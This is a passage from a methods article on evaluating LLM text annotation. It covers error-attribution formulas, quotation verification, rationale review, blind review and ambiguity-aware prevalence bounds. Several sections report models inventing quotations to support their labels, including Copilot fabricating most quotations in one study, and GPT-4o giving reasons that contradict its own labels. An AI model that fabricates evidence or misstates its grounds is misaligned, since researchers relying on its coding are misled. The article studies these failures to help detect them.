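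However, the distance between a model's code and the reference code doesn't show why they differ. A model could invent a quotation and still be only one step from the reference. Two defensible readings could also be far apart, if one careful coder reads a sentence as a joke and another reads it as an ultimatum. On a yes-or-no task, every error would be a boundary error. And it isn't obvious that different kinds of teaching moves have an order.

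For the human error rates, Xu and colleagues had two graduate students label a sample of texts from each task, using the same instructions as the models. With h as the students' rate and m as the model's, the formula for each type of error comes to:

> errors assigned to the task = h × m / (h + m)

GPT-5 was more accurate than the much older GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Nearly all the improvement came from a drop in errors assigned to the model, while errors assigned to the task changed by less than one percentage point. Changing the prompt had a similar effect. Xu and colleagues took the stability of the task errors as evidence that the method works, and suggested using it to estimate how much further prompting could improve a model.

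But the formula would often produce this result whatever the cause of the errors. Suppose people depart from the reference on 10% of the texts:

| Human rate | Model rate | Assigned to the task | Assigned to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

If a better model lowers the error rate from 0.30 to 0.20, the part assigned to the task falls by less than one percentage point, from 0.075 to 0.067, even if every error the better model avoided was on an ambiguous text. The task's part also can't exceed the human rate. When the model's rate is well above the human rate, the task's part changes little, so its stability is weak evidence that it measures ambiguity.

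In the last row, the model departs from the reference exactly as often as people do, but the formula still attributes half of the model's errors to the model itself. It would do so even if the model and the people had given the same labels to the same texts.

The formula uses only the two disagreement rates and ignores which texts they come from. Suppose a person and a model each depart from the reference on ten of 100 texts. If these are the same ten texts, there is reason to suspect the task or the reference labels. If they are 20 different texts, the two coders probably had separate difficulties. The formula assigns five of the model's errors to the task in both cases. A researcher who has the labels can count the texts on which both coders depart from the reference and compare the result with the one text expected by chance.

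The human rates are also imprecise because the main results come from only 20 texts per task, though Xu and colleagues found a similar distribution of errors with 30 and 40 texts. They also asked the two students to rank the tasks by how clear the categories were, and the rankings matched the kinds of errors the students made. That match supports the distinction between near and distant errors, but it doesn't validate the formula that divides those errors between the task and the model.

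### Can a model join a group of annotators unnoticed?

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, took another approach that doesn't treat any label as correct. They replaced one human annotator at a time with GPT-4o mini and recalculated the group's alpha. The model passed if the average change was reliably smaller than a margin based on the difference between two groups of people.

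The model passed on movie ratings, where alpha was 0.199 with or without it. It failed on judging whether political statements were true, although alpha barely changed there either, from 0.098 to 0.100. The margin for the political statements was very uncertain, so the failure is hard to interpret.

The test is also not very sensitive in large groups, because one annotator has little effect on overall agreement. The movie group had 19 people and the political group had 43. When random labels replaced a person, alpha fell only to 0.164 for the movies and 0.090 for the political statements. On the political statements, the random labels came closer to passing than the model did, with a p-value of 0.092 against 0.155. Human agreement was already so low that a careless annotator could hardly lower it further.

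A model could pass this test and still disagree with people about items on which they agree with each other, because alpha is calculated over the whole group and all the items at once. That would be a serious problem in a study of how people differ, and Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, warn against replacing human annotators with reasoning models in such studies. The successful result on movies is also little evidence of how well models read, because the model had no text to interpret, only a list of movies and an instruction to rate them as an average viewer would.

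## What evidence can separate an error from a defensible reading?

Labels alone show only where coders differ, no matter how many coders there are. To decide whether a disputed label is a mistake, a researcher also needs to know which words the coder relied on, why, and whether the codebook allows that reading. A computer can check some of this evidence quickly, but the rest takes careful reading.

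### Checking quotations

The simplest addition is to have every coder, human or model, copy the words that justify a label, so that a program can search the text for them. This check would catch the model's invented quotation about patience without anyone having to interpret the speech.

The prompt has to ask for exact quotations. In *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, researchers first let two models paraphrase what cancer patients had said. The paraphrases were hard to verify, so the researchers changed the prompt to require verbatim quotations.

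Models don't always comply, so the result also depends on how strictly the program compares. *EVis+* (2026) describes a system that draws insights from the geoscience literature, and its developers checked all 1,338 passages it quoted. They found that 24% matched the source exactly, 42% were at least 90% similar, 27% were looser paraphrases, and about 7% had no recognisable source. The share of bad quotations is therefore 76% if only exact matches count as good, but about 7% if loose paraphrases do too.

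Requiring an exact match can reject genuine quotations. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports a search for about five million quotations about plants and animals, in which some genuine ones failed only because the database stored quotation marks differently. But accepting a 90% match can let through a quotation whose meaning has been reversed, since inserting "not" into the minister's promise to sink a ship leaves the sentence about 95% identical to the original.

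The rate at which models fabricate quotations varies widely. In September 2024, Jowsey and colleagues had Microsoft's Copilot analyse five published collections of interviews and documents for *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*. They searched for each quotation, first whole and then in fragments. On average, 57.5% of the quotations in Copilot's analyses were fabricated. The figure for the published human analyses was apparently 14.8%, but one team had released only 15 of its 54 interviews, and the quotations missing from those may come from the others. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* used one of the same collections with a different procedure and found every sampled quotation from the model's analysis in the original data.

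A genuine quotation can still fail to support what the model claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines, and had them back each claim with a verbatim quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but a model judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the others had partial support. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Most of the claims were justifiable, but the model had quoted too little. A weak quotation is therefore a reason to reread the passage, but it doesn't prove that the label is wrong.

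In the minister's speech, the search would catch the invented sentence but not the misread one about the border, because the model quotes that one accurately. Quotations also help little with the label "no threat", because a coder who overlooked a threat has nothing to quote.

### Judging the reasons for a label

A reason connects the quoted words to the rule, so other people can judge whether the connection holds. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used reasons in *VariErr NLI* to separate errors from human label variation. Their annotators read pairs of statements and decided whether the second followed from the first ("entailment"), conflicted with it ("contradiction") or did neither ("neutral").

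In the first round, four annotators separately labelled 500 pairs. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, 1,933 reasons in all. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each reason made sense for its label. They saw all the reasons for a pair together, including their own, but without annotators' names. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

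In one pair, the first statement says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for preprints, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "entailment", but in the second round all four rejected the reason given for it, including the person who had written it. Another chose "contradiction" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That annotator later rejected this reason, but two of the other three accepted it. Whether "contradiction" counts as an error therefore depends on whether we use the later judgment of the annotator who chose it or that of most of the others.

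The annotators rejected 11% of their own reasons, and 129 of the 878 labels were errors by the study's definition. Removing the labels rejected by the annotators who gave them raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only labels that other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some of this increase is automatic, because deleting unpopular labels leaves the ones that people share. But real variation remained, as the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each after the annotators had reviewed their own reasons.

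Self-review is good at catching slips but not misreadings that the coder still believes. Other coders can catch those if they see the coder's reason for the label. When the majority is wrong, its members can also learn from a dissenting coder's reason. If one coder explains the minister's idiom about harvest time, the others can look it up, which they wouldn't know to do if they saw only that coder's vote.

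Judging annotators' reasons found slightly more errors than counting their labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few approvals their reasons had received from other annotators. Of the 100 most suspicious labels, 47 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection. Ranking by how many of the four annotators had chosen each label found 42. Votes from 100 crowd workers found 35, so the four careful annotators were more useful than the much larger crowd.

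Two rounds of expert work are expensive. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) gave both jobs to models. Four models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote reasons for the possible labels of the same 500 pairs, then scored each reason from 0 to 1. The prompt let them skip a label they couldn't justify, but they hardly ever did. Three of the models averaged 3.00 labels per pair, the maximum, and the fourth averaged 2.87, while people had averaged 1.76. A model's fluent argument for a label is poor evidence that the label is defensible if the same model will argue that one statement follows from another, contradicts it and does neither.

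The scores also depended on whether the model scored its reasons separately or together. The averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 when it scored one reason at a time, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.73 when it was given all its reasons for a pair together. It therefore seems wise to show reviewers the reasons for competing labels side by side.

These models were mostly weak at finding the errors that people had acknowledged. In the best setup, 31 of the 100 labels ranked most suspicious were such errors, and in the others between 12 and 26 were. Zuo and colleagues also removed the labels that the models rejected and used the rest to train two small language models to predict how a crowd would label new pairs. The filtering improved the small models' F1, in one case from 0.62 to 0.68, but in 23 of 24 tests it made them worse at predicting how the crowd's votes would divide. Newer models may do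 better, but a filter that improves training data isn't necessarily reliable on a single disputed label.

### Hiding where a label came from

A reviewer who knows that a label came from a model may reject or trust it too quickly. *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026), published in *JMIR Formative Research*, reports a useful way of sorting disputes but did not blind reviewers to the source of each label.

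Three medical students coded the transcript of an hour-long discussion in which four other students talked about an AI training tool. They developed their own codes, such as "history taking" and "excitement". GPT-4o separately proposed 137 codes for the same transcript. Two of the three coders then compared its codes with the human codebook and agreed on a category for each:

| Category | Meaning | GPT-4o's codes |
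|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Matches a human code | 43 (31%) |
| Reasonable alternative | The transcript supports it, but the human codebook lacks it | 36 (26%) |
| Not reasonable | The transcript doesn't support it, or it is illogical | 58 (42%) |

A simple comparison would have counted 94 of the codes as mismatches. According to the two raters, 36 of those, or 38%, were defensible.

The raters had helped write the codebook they were comparing with GPT-4o's codes. The study reports no blinding, and the raters probably couldn't have been blind to the source, since they knew their own codes. They may have been reluctant to accept ideas they had missed. The study also doesn't report how often they disagreed before settling on a category. The 38% is therefore a rough estimate from one transcript and one old model.

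The researchers then gave GPT-4o the finished codebook and had it decide whether each of 49 codes applied to each of 48 excerpts, a total of 2,352 decisions. The model and the human coders both applied the code in 94 cases and both left it out in 2,173. The researchers call the 57 cases where only the model applied the code "misfires" and the 28 where only the human coders did "misses".

Both names are accurate only if the human coders were right. One rater reread the disputed excerpts for the less reliable codes and found that some of GPT-4o's labels were plainly wrong. The model didn't apply "history taking" to an excerpt with the words "being able to practice that history-taking". It treated features that students merely wished for as things they had experienced, and it sometimes gave a reason that contradicted its own label. But many of the excerpts that only GPT-4o had coded as "excitement"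 did sound excited on a second reading. The study doesn't report how many, so we can't subtract them from the 57.

Liu and colleagues had five models and three people apply a codebook of 72 codes to 2,560 messages that educators had exchanged with an AI tool. An outside expert in education then compared pairs of code sets for the same message, without knowing who or what had produced them. By the usual standard of agreement with human coders, the models looked poor. On average, a person and a model shared 30% of the codes that either had used, compared with 52% for two people. But when the expert preferred one set in a pair from a person and a model, it was the person's 265 times and the model's 250 times.

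The result was nearly even overall but differed greatly between models and between codes. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people, and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37%. When only one side had used the code "tiered scaffolding" (support for students at different levels), the expert endorsed 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models'. For "inquiry and deep questions", the expert endorsed 23% of the human uses and 65% of the models'. The percentages for single codes are rough because half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed pairs.

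However, the expert's preferences don't show how many of the losing labels were errors. The expert could answer "both adequate" and did so in only 27 of 855 comparisons, but someone who finds two readings defensible may still prefer one and choose it. Researchers would learn more by hiding the source of each label and asking, for each one separately, whether the text and the codebook can justify it.

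Reviewers may also recognise a model's style. In *EVADE*, the models' reasons averaged 16 to 22 words, compared with 14 for people. A researcher can reduce this problem by rewriting all the reasons in a common format before the review.

A persuasive reason for a label can sway a reviewer even when its source is hidden. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) checked 360 labels that GPT-4o had given to emails evaluating open-source software projects. The reviewer had to judge each label only from the email and the code's definition, and could use GPT-4o's reason only to find the relevant passage and classify the mistake. Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge that reading the reason may still have influenced the judgment.

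Between 8% and 53% of the labels were invalid, depending on the code. For the code about following official policies, many of the invalid labels were on emails that debated what the policies required but didn't claim that a project did or didn't follow them. During the review, Dunivin and colleagues realised that their codebook hadn't made this distinction clear enough, so they tightened it and corrected some of the human labels. Some of GPT-4o's "errors" may therefore have been defensible under the original codebook, and a reviewer should record which version of the codebook a label violates.

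### Repeating the task and revising the codebook

Coding the same texts again separates slips from consistent readings, though a consistent reading can still be a mistake. When Liu and colleagues ran four of their models a second time, the models gave 71% to 99% of the messages exactly the same codes. Random variation therefore explains little of the models' disagreement with human coders.

Another test is whether a label changes when the prompt is changed slightly. Nakamura and colleagues found that most models changed their labels more often on the texts that had divided human coders. A label that depends on an irrelevant detail of the prompt needs review, even if the model repeats it every time with one version of the prompt.

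If the codebook may be at fault, the researcher can add a rule and have the texts coded again, preferably by people who haven't seen the earlier version. Suppose the new rule counts taking away a benefit as harm. If coders now agree about the fishing agreement but still disagree about the cold winter, the gap in the codebook caused only the dispute over the fishing agreement. Nakamura and colleagues recommend revising the rules until clearer instructions no longer resolve disagreements.

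### Who reviews the reviewers?

A sceptic could object that reviewing disputed cases runs into the same problem, because reviewers are coders too and they disagree. The two people who re-examined disputed fact-checks for Seo and colleagues initially agreed on only about half of them. A third person could break the tie, but might also be wrong. Liu and colleagues had one expert and concede that another might have sided with the human coders.

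No review can guarantee the correct answer, but some questions don't need another opinion. A text search shows whether the minister said the quoted words. Grammar shows who threatened to close the border, and reviewers who see the competing reasons will probably agree about it. If careful reviewers still disagree, the researcher can record the text as ambiguous without using a tie-breaker.

With this approach, one careless reviewer can make a clear text look ambiguous. A reviewer who calls a label defensible should therefore have to state the reading, point to the words that support it and name the rule that allows it.

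The sceptic could also object that people and models can invent a reason after choosing a label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) praises the VariErr data because its annotators wrote their reasons while labelling, which should reduce this problem. Models' reasons are harder to trust. In the medical education study, GPT-4o sometimes gave eloquent reasons that didn't match the excerpt.

An invented reason is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know how a model reached its label. It matters less when judging whether the label is defensible, because that depends on the text and the codebook. If the minister's words and the codebook's rule support "threat", the argument for that label is sound no matter when someone thought of it.

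The reason a coder gives for a single label is also weak evidence of how that coder generally reads. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a program to guess which of the four VariErr annotators wrote a label and its reason. It was right 57% of the time from one example and 96% of the time from the average of 50. Researchers should therefore compare a model's reasons across many texts to find out whether it consistently follows a different interpretation.

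### Sorting 20 disputed sentences

In the crisis speeches, the person and the model disagreed on 20 of 100 sentences. The researcher collects a quotation for every "threat" label and a reason for every disputed label, and has both coders label the disputed sentences again.

Two reviewers then get the 20 disputed sentences, mixed with 20 of the 80 on which the coders agreed. For each sentence, they see both labels and a reason for each, but not where the labels came from. Where the coders agreed, a model can write the reason for the label neither coder chose. The reviewers work separately and decide whether the text and the codebook can justify each label. Finally, the researcher fills any gaps in the codebook and has new coders label the affected sentences.

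The results might look like this:

| Finding | Sentences | Settled as "threat" | Settled as "no threat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model relied on invented words, and nothing else supports its label | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The model misread a clear sentence | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The human made a slip | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The codebook had a gap, and a new rule closed it | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Both labels are defensible | 8 | – | – |

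The model was wrong on six of the disputed sentences and the human on two. If the researcher had treated the human labels as correct, the model would have had 20 errors.

Reviewing the 20 sentences on which the coders agreed can reveal shared mistakes, which a review of disputes alone would miss. If the reviewers find no errors in these sentences, that is some evidence that the shared labels are right, but by the usual 95% standard, as many as nine of the 80 could still be wrong.

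### Ambiguity-aware bounds

The researcher still has to report how common threats are, although eight sentences have no single correct label. Nakamura and colleagues propose ambiguity-aware bounds, which show the lowest and highest possible result. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as "no", and the upper bound counts every one as "yes":

> lower bound = unambiguous "yes" texts / all texts
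>
> upper bound = (unambiguous "yes" texts + ambiguous texts) / all texts

Suppose a coder labels 50 of 100 texts "yes", and 20 of the 100 are ambiguous, including 10 of those labelled "yes". The other 40 "yes" texts are unambiguous, so the true share of "yes" texts lies between 40%, if none of the ambiguous texts count, and 60%, if all 20 do. In the sorted example, the coders agreed on 40 threats and the review settled five more, so the share of threats lies between 45% and 53%.

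The distance between these bounds is the share of ambiguous texts, so unlike a confidence interval, they won't narrow as you collect more speeches of the same kind. In this simple form, they also assume that every unambiguous text has the correct label, and shared mistakes could put the true share outside them. Nakamura and colleagues recommend treating a text as ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative can't be ruled out. Including too many texts only widens the bounds, while missing some can make them too narrow.

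Even wide bounds can support a conclusion. If threats make up 40% to 60% of the sentences before elections and 20% to 30% at other times, they are more common before elections no matter how anyone reads the ambiguous sentences. If the range at other times is 35% to 55%, the answer depends on how those sentences are read.

For a large collection, Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among several models as a first guess at which texts are ambiguous, then correct it with a random sample. Suppose the models disagree on 1,500 of 10,000 sentences, or 15%. Reviewers examine a random 500. The models disagreed on 70 of these, but the reviewers find 90 ambiguous. The first guess was therefore four percentage points too low in the sample, which raises the estimate for the whole collection from 15% to 19%. The bounds will be 19 points apart, subject to sampling error.

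### Writing up the comparison

Papers should always report kappa with the four counts behind it. The medical education study reports an average agreement of 96% and an average kappa of 0.71, but only the counts show that the people and GPT-4o both applied a code in just 94 of the 179 decisions where at least one of them did.

A full report would also include:

- the agreement between human coders on the same texts
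- how many quotations the researcher checked, how many were genuine, and how closely they had to match
- how many labels changed when the coders repeated the task
- how many disputed and undisputed texts the reviewers examined, and how many fell into each group
- whether the reviewers knew where the labels came from, and how often they agreed before any discussion
- the codebook, the prompt and the exact version of the model

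Each kind of evidence supports a different claim. For the 100 crisis sentences, the researcher could write:

| Evidence | A sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Kappa and the four counts | "The model and the human coder gave different labels to 20 of 100 sentences (kappa 0.60)." |
| Quotation search | "Two of the model's 50 quotations do not appear in the speeches." |
| Repeated runs | "The model gave the same label in all five runs for 17 of the 20 disputed sentences." |
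| Blind review | "Two reviewers who did not know the source of the labels found that the codebook could not justify six of the model's 20 disputed labels." |
| Recoding | "After we added two rules to the codebook, new coders agreed on four of the disputed sentences." |
| Ambiguity-aware bounds | "Between 45% and 53% of the sentences are threats, depending on how one reads eight ambiguous sentences." |

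The word "hallucination" fits only the two sentences where the model invented evidence. The researcher can call the four misreadings "errors", but not the 12 labels that were ambiguous or fell into a gap in the original codebook. If nobody has reviewed the disputed sentences, the report should call all 20 "disagreements" and state that the study did not determine which labels were right.
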